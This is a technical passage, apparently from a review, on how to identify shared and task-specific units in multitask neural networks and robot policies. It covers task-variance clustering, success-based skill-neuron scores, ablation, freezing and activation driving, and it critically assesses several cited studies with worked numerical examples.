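A task can contain several computations, and averaging over the whole task hides the differences between them. Driscoll and colleagues therefore computed variances separately for each period of a task, such as seeing a stimulus, holding it in memory and responding. They trained networks on 15 tasks and arranged the variances in a table of units by task periods. They then grouped both the units and the periods with hierarchical clustering, which builds a tree by merging the most similar items first.

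The network used different groups of units to respond, depending on what came before the response. One group varied when the network had to react immediately to a new stimulus, and another varied when it responded from memory. Whole-task scores would have made this hard to see, because both kinds of task end in a response. The equivalent for a robot arm would be a policy that uses one set of units to grasp a block it can see and another set when the gripper hides the block.

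Driscoll and colleagues also checked that the pattern came from training. The pattern of similarity between task periods matched more closely among trained networks of different designs than between trained and untrained networks. Comparing against untrained networks is a good control for robot policies too, since similar observations alone can make an untrained network's units respond alike in two tasks.

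They also tested the profiles by training a network on all tasks but one, then training only the weights from the held-out task's label. Three tasks had a period whose variance pattern resembled no other period's. The network learned two of them less well this way than when all of its weights could change, as expected if it lacked suitable units to reuse. It learned the third easily by either method, so an unusual profile isn't a reliable sign that the network lacks units it can reuse for a task.

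Graded scores still require a cutoff later, when the units are grouped into clusters. Driscoll and colleagues acknowledge that the height at which they cut the clustering tree is arbitrary, and they sometimes combined neighbouring clusters when testing what the units did.

#### The activation function

Whether any of these clusters appear depends heavily on the activation function. Yang's team trained 256 networks with different designs. Among those that learned the tasks, more than 80% of networks with ReLU or softplus (a smooth version of ReLU) had more than five clusters. About 80% of those with tanh, or with a tanh whose negative outputs were set to zero, had only two clusters, the minimum the clustering allowed. Penalties on large weights and activations had much less effect.

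Driscoll and colleagues likewise found that units had selective profiles in networks with non-negative outputs but not in tanh networks. They argue that a network needs to keep computations that might interfere with each other in separate directions of its activity, and that giving them different units does this with the smallest penalty when outputs can't be negative and training penalises large activations. In tanh networks, they found similar relations between task periods, but the groups did not line up with individual units. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* supports this with results from a pair of tasks. In a softplus network, 74% of units were specialised, compared with 30% in a tanh network, but combining the tanh network's units into subspaces could still separate the two tasks.

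The two explanations differ slightly. The rectified tanh in the original study never goes below zero and still produced few clusters, which suggests that it matters whether outputs level off at a maximum. ReLU outputs are non-negative and have no maximum, so both explanations predict specialised units in ReLU networks. But a tanh policy with no specialised units may still have separate mechanisms for its tasks.

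#### A network trained by reward

Yang's and Driscoll's networks learned from examples of correct outputs. Battista, Padoa-Schioppa and Wang (2026), in *A neural circuit framework for economic choice*, trained theirs with PPO, which makes them closer to robot policies. A single network learned five tasks that involved choosing between goods. The basic task offered different quantities of two goods. The others added uncertain outcomes, bundles of goods, a third option, or a delay between the two offers.

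Clustering the units by task variance gave both shared and specialised clusters. Battista and colleagues interpret them as a common core for making choices, plus modules for particular tasks. That seems plausible for tasks this similar, since all five require the network to estimate values and pick the largest.

However, the size of a shared cluster is a poor measure of how many things the tasks have in common. The activity in each two-option task varied along only about two dimensions, corresponding roughly to the value of the chosen option and the choice itself, so many units must have varied together. The same recurrent units also fed two outputs, one for the action and one for the expected reward. A unit could be shared because all the tasks need a reward estimate, even if it had little influence on the actions. In a robot agent whose policy and value estimate share layers, the analyst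 would have to separate these two roles.

### Using task variance on a robot policy

These networks are recurrent, and their trials have a fixed structure and simple stimuli that the experimenter controls. The calculation also works for a ReLU robot policy, because it needs only outputs recorded under comparable conditions, but those conditions are harder to get with a robot.

A given time step has to fall at the same stage of the task in every episode. If the arm touches the block at step 30 in one episode and at step 45 in another, a comparison at step 40 would set a grasp against a reach, and the variance would reflect the difference in timing. It is better to align the episodes at a physical event, such as first contact, and use a short stretch of steps on either side. The policy should also take its most likely action at each step, since random exploration would add variance.

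FTV also depends on the range of conditions in each task. If the block can start anywhere on the table but always goes into the same box, a unit that tracks positions will vary much more in reaching than in placing, even if the policy uses it identically in both. The analyst should match the ranges where possible, or at least avoid treating an FTV of 0.78 as a property of the unit alone.

For a policy with a task label, the analyst can avoid both problems by computing each unit's variance across the reference states under each label. Unit A from the earlier example, which ignores the label, would have the same variance under both labels and so an FTV of zero. Unit B, which the reach label switches off, would vary only under the place label. Variance computed on visited states can't distinguish the two units any better than a mask can.

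Task variance also misses units whose output is constant within each task but differs between tasks. The original study excluded such units by design, because it measured how units respond to stimuli. In a robot policy, these may be the units that switch the behaviour, so the analyst should compare their mean outputs across tasks before discarding them.

The order of training can also change the result. When Yang's team trained networks on one task after another, using a technique that protected weights important for earlier tasks, the three-peaked division between the two attention tasks largely disappeared, and most units were involved in both. So an engineer who finds few task-specific units in a policy trained this way can't conclude that the tasks require few separate units.

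### Scores tied to success

A unit's activation can vary with the input without the unit being useful. Lan and colleagues instead look for units whose activation accompanies good performance. They call these units "RL skill neurons" and protect them with a method called Neuron-level Balance between Stability and Plasticity (NBSP).

The method records a unit's activation *a*(*t*) and a measure of progress towards the goal, *q*(*t*), at each step. In Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, *q* is typically 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 otherwise. In Atari games, it is the total reward in an episode. The method then asks how often the two agree about being above average:

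Acc = share of steps on which "*a*(*t*) is above its average" and "*q*(*t*) is above its average" are both true or both false

A unit that is reliably low when the agent succeeds is as informative as one that is reliably high, so the final score is

Score = max(Acc, 1 − Acc)

The score runs from 0.5 to 1. The method ranks all units outside the last layer and takes the highest-scoring ones as skill neurons. Since the method compares each unit only with its own average, rescaling a unit's activations doesn't change its score.

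In an invented example, an analyst records 1,000 steps, and 400 count as successful. A unit is above its average on 350 of the successful steps and not above it on 550 of the 600 unsuccessful ones. It agrees with success on 350 + 550 = 900 of the 1,000 steps, so its score is 0.9.

A dead unit is never above its average, so it agrees on all 600 unsuccessful steps and scores 0.6. If only 100 of the 1,000 steps were successful, it would score 0.9, as high as the good predictor in the first recording. With a policy that always succeeds, *q* is never above its average either, and the dead unit scores 1. The formula therefore needs recordings with a reasonable balance of successes and failures, for instance from agents at different stages of training. Removing dead units first would help, but units that rarely fire have nearly the same problem. A simple correction is to compute the agreement separately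 for successful and unsuccessful steps and average the two. Any dead unit then scores 0.5, while the good predictor still scores about 0.90.

Taking the maximum also discards the direction of the relationship. A unit that tracks how far a drawer is open would be high when the agent succeeds at opening it and low when it succeeds at closing it, so it would score high in both tasks. Calling this unit shared seems right, but it represents the state of the drawer, not a skill common to both tasks. Keeping Acc itself for each task would make this visible.

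### Protecting high-scoring units during training

NBSP uses the scores to slow down changes to the selected units while the agent learns its next task. It multiplies the gradient for a skill neuron's incoming weights by

α(1 − Score)

with α = 0.2, and leaves the gradients of all other units alone. A unit with a score of 0.9 keeps only 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% of its gradient. Even a unit with the lowest possible score would keep just 10%, so selecting a unit matters more than its exact score. (Adam, a common optimiser, divides each gradient by its recent typical size, which would largely cancel a constant factor. With Adam, one should scale the final weight update instead.)

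Slowing updates to a unit's incoming weights doesn't keep its behaviour constant, because the units that feed into it can still change. NBSP therefore also stores some experience from earlier tasks and trains on it at regular intervals.

Lan and colleagues tested the method on sequences of two or four Meta-World tasks, going through each sequence twice. The table compares the method's average success rate on the tasks learned so far with that of the best of seven other methods. Forgetting is the average drop from a task's earlier best success rate.

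| Task sequence | NBSP, success | Best other method, success | NBSP, forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open window, close window | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| Open drawer, close drawer | 0.96 | 0.68 | 0.07 |
| Press button, open window | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Open and close window, open and close drawer | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Press button, close window, open door, close drawer | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.34 |

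These are large improvements, though the agents still forgot a lot with four tasks. The Atari results are more mixed. Average normalised reward was 0.87 on Pong followed by Bowling, compared with 0.66 for the best alternative. On BankHeist followed by Alien, it was 0.57 compared with 0.48. The second difference could easily be noise, because each method had only three runs and the alternative had a spread of 0.14. Forgetting was also still 0.65.

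The table doesn't show how much of the gain comes from selecting the right units, because NBSP combines selection with replay. For that, the ablations on the button and window sequence are more useful:

| Version | Success | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Neither technique | 0.62 | 0.99 |
| Replay only | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Gradient masking only | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Both | 0.95 | 0.08 |
| Random units in place of skill neurons | 0.72 | 0.70 |

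Each technique helps a little alone, and together they help far more than the sum of their separate effects. Protecting random units gave about the same success rate as replay alone, so the choice of which units to protect mattered on this sequence. Random selection also did worse on the other two pairs of tasks, with success rates of 0.78 and 0.72.

This is better evidence for the scores than a correlation with success, because it shows that they help to choose units worth protecting. But the scores were compared only with random selection, and choosing the units with the highest task variance, or the most active ones, might have worked just as well. It is also unclear whether the selected units contain a skill or only respond to its outcome, since preserving a unit that detects an open drawer could help the agent relearn how to open one.

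Part of the benefit came from protecting units outside the policy. The training algorithm, SAC, uses one network to choose actions and others to estimate their value. Across the three pairs of tasks, protecting only the policy gave success rates of 0.76 to 0.81, and protecting only the value networks gave 0.79 to 0.86. Protecting the value networks did slightly better on every pair, although the differences were small given only three runs. Lan and colleagues point out that the policy learns from the value estimates, so if those drift towards the new task, the policy does too. Protecting the right units in the policy alone may therefore fail to preserve the old skill.

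Success also depended on how many units the method protected, peaking at about 20%. Protecting fewer presumably missed some useful units, and protecting more left too few free to learn the new task. Like the top *k* per cent rule for masks, this method fixes the number of skill neurons in advance, so the 20% that worked for one sequence is not an estimate of how many units a skill occupies.

### Choosing a score

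For a small ReLU policy, a mask is enough to find units that one task doesn't use at all, because a graded score adds nothing for a unit that is always off. Masks also work well for a first look at a few tasks, as long as most units are clearly on in some tasks and clearly off in others.

Variance is the better choice when many units are on almost everywhere, since nearly all of them would count as shared under a mask. It is also better for tanh policies, although a lack of specialised units is harder to interpret there. It takes little extra work if the analyst already has recordings under matched conditions. In a ReLU policy, the analyst can combine the two methods by finding the units that are on in both reaching and placing, then ranking them by FTV. Units with an FTV near zero are the best candidates for real sharing, and those near 1 or −1 probably matter mainly for one task.

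A success-based score also needs a record of how well the agent did and enough failures to compare with the successes. If a finished policy rarely fails, collecting failures means making the tasks harder or using earlier versions of the network, whose units may have had different roles. That is rarely worthwhile just to label units. A success-based score makes more sense when the agent is about to learn another task, because training has already produced both successes and failures, and the engineer can check directly whether protecting the high-scoring units preserves the old skill.

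## Testing the labels by removing, freezing and driving units

A label such as "specific to reaching" is based only on when a unit is active, so it is a hypothesis about what the unit does for the policy. Even for single image classes, *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* reports only a weak correlation (magnitude about 0.22) between a unit's selectivity and the largest drop in accuracy from removing it. Some highly selective units were critical for a class, but many were unimportant.

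To test a label, the analyst has to intervene on the units and observe what the policy does. The analyst can remove units, freeze their weights while the network trains on something else, or drive their outputs to a chosen value.

### Removing one set of units at a time

Suppose the masks for reaching and placing give 12 reach-only units, 12 place-only units and 30 shared units. The test then goes as follows:

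1. Run the intact policy on both tasks from a fixed list of starting states.
2. Remove the 12 reach-only units and measure both tasks from the same starting states.
3. Restore them, remove the 12 place-only units and measure both tasks again.
4. Do the same with 12 of the shared units, averaging over several choices of 12.
5. Do the same with many random sets of 12 units that match the labelled set in layer and mean activation.

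Each placing episode has to start with the block already in the gripper. Otherwise, an arm that can no longer grasp would also fail at placing, and the damage would look more general than it is.

If the labels are right, removing the reach-only units harms reaching but not placing, and removing the place-only units does the reverse. This is a double dissociation, which *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* describes as the gold standard in neuroscience for showing that two functions rely on separable mechanisms. The table shows invented success rates (in per cent, reaching first and placing second) for a true double dissociation and two ways the test can fail.

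| Units removed | Double dissociation | Redundant units | Damage to every task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 / 92 | 95 / 92 | 95 / 92 |
| 12 reach-only | 35 / 91 | 94 / 92 | 40 / 45 |
| 12 place-only | 94 / 30 | 95 / 90 | 48 / 38 |
| 12 shared | 40 / 38 | 80 / 78 | 41 / 40 |
| 12 random, matched | 55 / 53 | 88 / 85 | 42 / 44 |

If the reach-only units are already off throughout placing, setting them to zero can't affect placing. Half of the double dissociation is then guaranteed, and the test shows only whether reaching suffers. Removing these units can damage both tasks only if some of them fire occasionally during placing or are set to a value other than zero.

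Removing the random sets shows how much harm comes from losing any 12 units. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) uses a random control for this reason. It also spreads its targeted damage proportionally across layers, so that a single critical layer can't explain the result. The simplest way to guard against this in a policy is to draw each random set from the same layers as the labelled set.

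Matching on activation is harder, because most units that are as active in reaching as the reach-only units will be shared, and removing them may harm reaching just as much. The difference between the drops in reaching and placing is therefore a better comparison than the drop in reaching alone. In the double-dissociation column, removing the reach-only units lowers success by 60 points in reaching and 1 in placing, while removing the random sets lowers it by 40 and 39. In the last column, removing the reach-only units lowers success by 55 and 47 points, a difference of 8, compared with a difference of 5 for the random sets. With 100 episodes per task, a success rate of 90% has a standard error of 3 points, so 8 against 5 is no evidence for the label. Since rescaling a unit changes its mean activation, the match should use the mean multiplied by the norm of the outgoing weights.

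*Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* shows that labels can fail this test even when recordings suggest that units are specialised. The study trained recurrent networks on 11 cognitive tasks and scored double dissociations with an index that weighs selective damage against collateral damage. It labelled units by their fractional task variance in two tasks that shared no computational requirements. Removing the labelled units gave an index of 0.59 in a softplus network. In a tanh network, where 30% of units had seemed specialised, the index was 0.00 because collateral damage outweighed the selective damage. Searching for a better assignment of units raised it only to 0.08, so poor labelling was not the main problem.

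### When removal does no harm

If removing the reach-only units leaves reaching intact, they may be irrelevant, or other units may serve the same function. Suppose a unit in the next layer has a bias of −0.3 and receives 0.5 from each of two identical units, for a total of 0.7. Removing either one leaves 0.2, so the unit stays on, and testing them one at a time would suggest that neither matters. Removing both leaves −0.3, which turns the unit off.

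Removing a whole set of units helps when two units are near copies of each other, but only if both have the same label. If one copy is active during placing just often enough to pass the threshold, it counts as shared and stays in the network when the analyst removes the reach-only units. The analyst can group near copies before the test and remove each group together. The analyst can also rank the units and remove a growing share of them, as *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) does to imitate brain damage of increasing severity.

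The reverse experiment, keeping only some units and removing the rest, helps to tell irrelevant units from redundant ones. *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026) ran a version of this with weights. It trained a ReLU network with three layers of 300 units on five arithmetic rules, then kept only the weights in the masks of selected rules. The reduced networks still performed those rules but did worse on the others.

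Removing the reach-only units from the robot arm's full network did no harm, which could mean either that they are irrelevant to reaching or that they are redundant with units outside the shared and reach-only sets. Comparing a network that keeps only the shared units with one that keeps both sets would help distinguish these explanations. The arm should reach equally well in both cases if the reach-only units are irrelevant, whereas adding them should restore reaching if they are redundant.

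### What to put in place of a removed unit

Removing a unit means replacing its output with another value, and the choice of value can change the result. The usual choices are zero, the unit's mean output over a set of states, and its output in some other state (resampling).

A unit that is always on during reaching might have an output between 1.9 and 2.1. Suppose its weight to a unit in the next layer is 0.4, and the second unit's other inputs and bias add up to −0.5. The second unit's total input is then between 0.26 and 0.34, so it is always on too. If the analyst sets the first unit's output to zero, the total drops to −0.5 and the second unit turns off in every state. If the analyst sets the output to its mean of 2 instead, the total is 0.3, which is always within 0.04 of the original value.

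The first unit barely varied, so it carried almost no information about the state. Zeroing it did damage because it removed a constant input of 0.8 to the next unit, and adding 0.8 to that unit's bias would repair nearly all of the damage. Zero ablation therefore exaggerates the importance of units that are always on. These units also count as shared in every mask, so shared units look more essential than they are.

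The mean isn't always a better replacement. The table compares the three replacements for the always-on unit and for a rare unit, which outputs 2 in 5% of states and 0 in the rest.

| Replacement | Always-on unit | Rare unit |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Output falls by about 2 in every state | Output changes in 5% of states |
| Mean | Output changes by at most 0.1 | Output is 0.1, a value it never normally takes, in every state |
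| Value from a random state | Output changes by at most 0.2 | Output changes in 9.5% of states, and half of these are false firings |

For a ReLU unit that is usually off, zero is the natural choice because the next layer sees it all the time.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways that replacing a component's output can hurt performance. The replacement deletes the information the original output carried, and only the harm from this deletion measures the component's importance. It may also insert false information, which they call spoofing. The false value can make the network treat one input as another, or it can conflict with the other activations and produce a combination that never occurred in training.

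Their remedy is to replace the output with whichever constant does the least damage:

*a*\* = the value of *a* that minimises the average loss when the component always outputs *a*

The best constant also carries no information about the input, so any extra loss from zero, the mean or resampling must come from spoofing. They tested this on a small language model that had to complete sentences with the right person's name. For the median component, the loss with the best constant was 11.1% of the loss from zeroing, 33.0% of that from the mean and 17.7% of that from resampling. Zeroing therefore inflated the component's apparent importance about ninefold. These components were attention heads and whole blocks of units, for which zero may be an unusual output, so the inflation is probably smaller for ReLU units that are often off.

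One can search for the best constant without running new episodes, by trying a range of values on the recorded states and keeping the one that leaves the actions closest to the intact policy's.

The analyst also has to decide which states to average over. The unit in the earlier example always outputs 1 in reaching and 3 in grasping, so its output identifies the task. Replacing that output with the mean for the current task changes nothing, while replacing it with the pooled mean of 2 removes the task signal. But the pooled mean is a poor replacement for a reach-only unit, because it would switch the unit on during placing, when it is normally off, and could harm placing as a result. It seems safest to set task-specific ReLU units to zero, use the mean or the best constant for shared ones, and check whether the conclusion holds under a different method.

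The choice of replacement value matters even more when the analyst removes everything outside a chosen set. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that replacing the removed components with zeros required keeping more of the model to maintain performance.

Two other methods are less suitable for testing labels. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) lists adding random noise to an activation as a common ablation, but the noisy output still depends on the input, so some of the information remains. *Component-Level Lesioning* compares zeroing units with giving them new random weights. A unit with random weights keeps firing, so any damage may come from its new output rather than the loss of the old one.

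### Ablation in trained agents

*How Do You Act?* was an early attempt to apply ablation to a reinforcement-learning agent. The researchers trained an agent separately on three tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, balancing a pole on a cart, and swinging up a pendulum. The policy had 400 ReLU units in its first hidden layer and 300 in its second. The researchers set a window of neighbouring units to zero for a whole episode, then moved the window by 10 units and repeated the test. The windows covered 5% to 90% of a layer.

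In the swing-up task with the cart, single units in the first layer correlated only weakly with the intact agent's actions. But zeroing units 100 to 119, or units 270 to 289, made the agent fail, while zeroing almost any other 20 consecutive units left its score close to normal. The researchers concluded that units contribute as part of larger groups. That is plausible, and the two findings are compatible, since 20 units that each correlate weakly with the action can still determine it together.

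The order of units in a layer is arbitrary, so each window amounts to a random set, and the experiment indicates how much the effect of removal varies between random sets. An analyst who used only one random set as a control might pick the equivalent of units 100 to 119 and conclude that removing any set of units makes the policy fail. Removing some windows improved the score, perhaps because those units had been counteracting others.

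The effects also differed between layers. Removing 30% of the first layer harmed most attempts at both swing-up tasks but had no effect on balancing. Removing 30% of the second layer nearly always did severe harm in the two cart tasks but did so much less often in the pendulum task. The researchers suggest that the first layer represents how to swing up and the second how to control a cart. Each task had its own trained network, so this apparent double dissociation doesn't show which units a single network would share between tasks. Balancing may also be easy enough that a network can still do it after losing many units.

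Makino compared a targeted set of units with a control set of the same size. Agents first learned two subtasks, moving to the centre of an arena and "licking" (an action that earned a reward when it exceeded a threshold). They then learned a composite task, moving to a different spot and licking there. Each agent had separate networks for choosing actions and for estimating their value. The value estimate for the composite task started as the average of the estimates from the two subtasks, which let the agents learn the task quickly.

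Makino looked for units in the value networks whose activity tracked a subtask's action values more closely than in shuffled data. Before training on the composite task, Makino set all or half of these units to zero. As a control, Makino zeroed the same number of other units as in the full ablation.

| Units set to zero | Share of all units (movement / licking) | Effect on learning the composite task |
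|---|---|---|
| All value-representing units | 11.3% / 14.0% | Slower than control (*P* < 0.001) |
| Half of them | 5.8% / 7.1% | Slower than control (*P* = 0.006) |
| Other units, same number as in the full ablation | 11.3% / 14.0% | No clear difference from no ablation (*P* = 0.83) |

The half ablation is the more persuasive result because it slowed learning more than the control did while removing half as many units. With six agents, the design supports the claim that the composite task reused units from the subtasks. However, the control matched the number of units but not their activity. A unit that represents a value has to vary, while the control could include nearly silent units, and removing those would have little effect under any theory.

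The result also does not show that the policy shares units between movement and licking, because the units were in the networks that estimate value and affected the policy only through training. Makino measured the effect of removing movement and licking units together, so the experiment did not test whether each set serves its own subtask.

*The Emergence of Abstract and Episodic Neurons in Episodic Meta-RL* (2021) comes closer to testing thresholded labels. The study scored each unit in an agent's memory and used a threshold to split the units into "episodic" and "abstract" ones. It then zeroed one group or the other and measured how many steps the agent took before fixating on an object and how well the agent did on its first trial, which reflects its memory of recurring objects. Removing episodic units with scores above 0.9 cut first-trial performance by 30% but barely changed the number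 of steps. Removing abstract units made both measures worse. This single dissociation suggests that the episodic units serve memory in particular, but the abstract units may just be more important for everything.

Success rates can also hide how a damaged policy fails. Merel and colleagues ranked the units of their virtual rodent by how much their activity changed during two stereotyped movements, one of them a spinning jump towards a target. They then held selected units at their mean activity in the middle of the task. Doing this to 64 units in the last layer of the policy disrupted the jump. Silencing units in an earlier part of the network, its core, mostly left the jump intact, but the rodent sometimes missed the target. An analyst who recorded only success or failure might have given both sets of units the same label.

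### Freezing weights during further training

Ablation shows whether a trained policy depends on a unit, but not whether a new task could use the unit without changing it. Freezing tests this by keeping the unit's incoming weights constant while the network trains on the new task. Lan and colleagues' gradient masking is a milder form of freezing. Jhunjhunwala and colleagues compared freezing equal-sized sets of units in matched training runs.

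Freezing units specific to an earlier task may have no effect on learning a new one, since training barely changes the weights of a ReLU unit that stays inactive in the new task. Freezing shared units is a more informative test because they are active in the new task, so training can change their weights.

Suppose a policy can already reach. The analyst freezes the weights of the units that are active both during reaching and when the policy first attempts placing, then trains the policy on placing. If it learns well, the analyst removes the frozen units and measures placing again. A large drop in performance would mean that placing relies on units whose weights came entirely from reaching, which is stronger evidence of reuse than two overlapping masks. If performance doesn't drop, the policy has probably learned to place without those units.

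If the policy learns placing badly, placing may need those particular units to change, or the network may have too few free units left. Freezing random sets of the same size in the same layers would help separate these explanations, because a shortage of free units should impair learning in both cases.

As with gradient masking, a frozen unit can still change its behaviour if the earlier layers change. Freezing those layers too prevents this but limits what the policy can learn. Some optimisers keep changing a weight after its gradient becomes zero, so the analyst should also restore the frozen weights after each update.

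### Driving a unit to a chosen value

Driving a unit means forcing its output to a chosen value while the policy runs. This tests what the unit can make the policy do. *Human-AI Shared Control via Policy Dissection* took the idea from experiments in which electrical stimulation of the motor cortex made monkeys perform meaningful movements. It looks for units that control attributes of a robot's movement, such as its speed or turning rate:

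1. Record every unit and every attribute over several episodes.
2. Split each recording into overlapping windows of 64 steps and compute the strength of each frequency in each window. The result is a spectrogram.
3. For each attribute, choose the unit whose spectrogram is closest to that of the attribute.
4. Find the attribute's dominant frequency and the average phase difference *p* between the unit and the attribute at that frequency.
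5. Set the unit's output to *v* = *cρ*, where *ρ* = 1 − |2*p*|/π.

If the unit and the attribute rise and fall together, *p* is 0 and *ρ* is 1. If one rises as the other falls, *p* is π and *ρ* is −1, so the method reverses the sign. The size *c* is usually set by trying different values and watching the robot.

The matching step depends on the scale of a unit's output, so rescaling a ReLU unit could change which unit the method chooses. This matters less for the tanh units in the main driving experiments.

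In those experiments, the researchers trained policies on 50 simulated road maps with light traffic and tested them on 20 new maps with more cars and with obstacles. A human could press keys that drove the units for braking or changing lanes. For a policy trained with PPO, this raised the success rate from 75% to 95% and cut the average collision cost per episode from 3.37 to 0.05. A ReLU version reached 88%. When the human instead took over the steering and throttle, the success rate was 92%, but the human had to act on about 31 steps per episode, compared with fewer than three when using the keys.

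Driving these units gave people effective control, but because a human decided when to brake, the results don't show that the policy itself used the same units for braking. The same caution applies to a two-legged robot that had learned only to move forward. People could make it crouch, jump and do a backflip by driving selected units. The backflip required driving units related to height, pitch and knee force together, and the researchers had to set a stopping time to keep the robot from flipping continuously. They seem more likely to have combined simpler effects into a new movement than to have found a stored backflip.

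The study compared driven policies with undriven ones and with human control, but not with policies in which other units were driven just as hard. The effects may therefore not be specific to the selected units, because a large enough change to many units might slow or turn a robot. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) includes this control for OpenVLA, a large robot policy. For 12 of 14 directions of movement, driving one internal feature raised the share of steps in that direction from at most 25% to at least 92%. Driving other active features, or changing the activations by the same amount in a random direction, never raised the share by more than 8 percentage points. Each feature combines many units, though, so the result is stronger evidence for driving as a method than for driving single units.

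*Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), another later study, addresses the choice of *c* by using feedback to adjust how strongly it drives the selected units while the robot works. It first discards units that seem to have several unrelated meanings. This is sensible for controlling a robot, but it would bias a study of sharing, because it removes units with several roles, which such a study is meant to find.

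The effect of driving a unit up may also be a poor guide to what happens without it. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) found that adding a particular pattern of activations made an agent more likely to go to the top-right corner of a maze. Subtracting the pattern didn't make the agent less likely to go there, so the agent apparently didn't need it for that behaviour.

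The analyst can test a shared unit by forcing it to the same value in both reaching and placing and comparing how the actions change. The value should lie within the range that the unit normally reaches in both tasks, which rules out negative values for a ReLU unit. If forcing the unit closes the gripper in both tasks, later layers treat its output the same way in both. If it closes the gripper in reaching but raises the arm in placing, both tasks use the unit, but it has a different function in each.

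## What the divisions have shown about learned skills

Few studies have recorded a trained agent's hidden units to find which ones its skills share. The most thorough is by Jhunjhunwala and colleagues, who studied a simulated four-legged robot that learned to walk, wiggle and bob in turn. One group of units changed less than the others when the robot switched behaviours, and the researchers interpret that group as a minimal "self".

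### A stable group of units in a four-legged robot

The robot cycled through the three behaviours 50 times in each of ten independent runs. Only the reward changed from one phase to the next. A phase ended once the robot's reward had levelled off above a minimum, so every policy compared could perform its current behaviour.

The threshold in this study applies to the similarity between units, not to their activation. The analysis of each layer goes as follows:

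1. Pool one successful episode from each policy, draw a fixed set of reference states from the pool, and run every policy on it.
2. Standardise each unit's outputs to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, and drop units that hardly vary.
3. Compute the cosine similarity of every pair of units, which after standardising is the same as their correlation. Link the pair if it is at least 0.70 in size, whether positive or negative. Units connected by links, directly or through others, form a group.
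4. Match the units of each policy one to one with those of the next.
5. Give each matched unit a persistence score.

A unit's persistence score is the average of two similarities. The activation term compares the unit's outputs on the reference states before and after the switch. The relation term compares its correlations with all the other units in the layer before and after the switch. The candidate "self" is the largest group in each layer, and the analysis pools all the remaining units as "task" units.

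The groups settled at roughly these sizes after the early cycles. The last row is what remains of the 150 units in each layer.

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest group | 80 | 30 |
| All other live units | 60 | 80 |
| Dead units | 10 | 40 |

Jhunjhunwala and colleagues attribute the smaller group in layer 2 partly to dead units. Dead units can't be the whole explanation, because even among live units, the largest group's share falls from about 57% in layer 1 to 27% in layer 2.

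When behaviour switched, the persistence of the other units fell by an average of 16.9 percentage points more than that of the largest group. The paper reports a p-value of about 10⁻⁵⁹⁵⁶ for this gap, based on 916 switches, but warns against taking it literally because switches within a run aren't independent. A cruder calculation is enough to show that the gap is real, though its cause is harder to establish. The gap had a standard deviation of 3.1 points across switches, so even if each of the ten runs counted as a single observation with that spread, the standard error would be only about 1 point.

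As a control, the team trained eight networks on walking alone for the same number of phases. The largest groups in these networks stayed very small in both layers. They were hardly more persistent than the other units in layer 1 and only modestly more persistent in layer 2. Networks trained only to wiggle or only to bob gave similar results.

#### Does the score favour large groups?

It probably does, because of the relation term. Suppose a layer has *H* live units, and a unit belongs to a group of *n*. Its correlation with every member of the group is *r*, both before and after the switch. Its correlations with units outside the group are small random numbers with standard deviation *s*, and those before the switch are unrelated to those after it. The relation term is then roughly

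*nr*² / (*nr*² + (*H* − *n*)*s*²)

With *H* = 140, *r* = 0.8 and *s* = 0.1, this is 0.99 for a unit in a group of 80 and 0.70 for a unit in a group of five. Both units kept exactly the same relations within their groups, but the list for the unit in the small group has 135 unstable correlations and only five stable ones, so it looks less persistent. The relation term makes up half of the score, so this difference alone would produce a 14-point gap. These numbers are invented, and the true effect could be much smaller or larger.

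Matching may add to the advantage. If a unit in a large group changes its role, the matching algorithm can often pair it with another member that behaves much as the first unit used to, which isn't possible for a unit with no close neighbours.

The walking control doesn't rule out this bias. Its largest groups were tiny and would have gained little from their size, so the bias would also produce a small gap. Some evidence suggests that group size isn't the only factor. When the team repeated the experiment with a six-legged robot, the largest group was bigger in layer 1, but the persistence gap was wider in layer 2. A simple check would be to compute the relation term for each unit from the same number of group members, or to report the activation term alone.

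The control shows that long training alone doesn't create a large group. The size of the group is therefore better evidence than the persistence gap that varied training has an effect.

Even the difference in size may depend on the reference states. The states for the main experiment come from three behaviours, while those for the control presumably come from walking alone. Suppose two units are uncorrelated within each behaviour and have a variance of 1 there, but both average 1 in walking and wiggling and 5 in bobbing. Their correlation is 0.78 over the pooled states, which is enough to link them, but zero over the walking states alone. Some of the large group could therefore reflect the variety of the states rather than anything the network learned from varied training. Running the walk-only networks on the states from all three behaviours would show whether it does.

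#### The choice of 0.70

The threshold could also matter, because two unrelated units can end up in the same group if they are linked through other units. If two units each have a correlation of 0.70 with a third, their correlation with each other can be as low as −0.02.

The team tried twelve thresholds from 0.50 to 1.00. At low thresholds, most of layer 1 merged into a single group, and at very high ones the largest group almost disappeared. The persistence gap stayed clearly positive through the middle of the range and collapsed at thresholds of about 0.95 and above. So the gap appears without choosing exactly 0.70, but the figure of 80 units depends on that choice.

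The threshold had to be 0.55 for the six-legged robot and was 0.90 for a simulated arm in a further experiment, so their group sizes aren't comparable with those of the four-legged robot. The sweep for the four-legged robot covered only the runs with three behaviours, so it doesn't show whether the walk-only networks would form a large group at 0.55. They might, since their units may be only a little less correlated.

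#### Freezing and damaging the group

To test whether the group matters, the team intervened while the robot was learning its next behaviour. In one experiment, they froze the incoming weights of units in the largest group or of an equal number of other units. In another, they damaged up to 40 units per layer by giving them new random weights of a similar overall size. They compared runs with the same switch of behaviour, random seed and starting point.

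| | Freezing | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Matched pairs of runs | 594 | 504 |
| Better result when the intervention hit | the largest group | the other units |
| Median advantage, as a percentage of the evaluation window | 1.6% | 0.6% |
| Resampled comparisons in the same direction | 92.7% | 91.3% |

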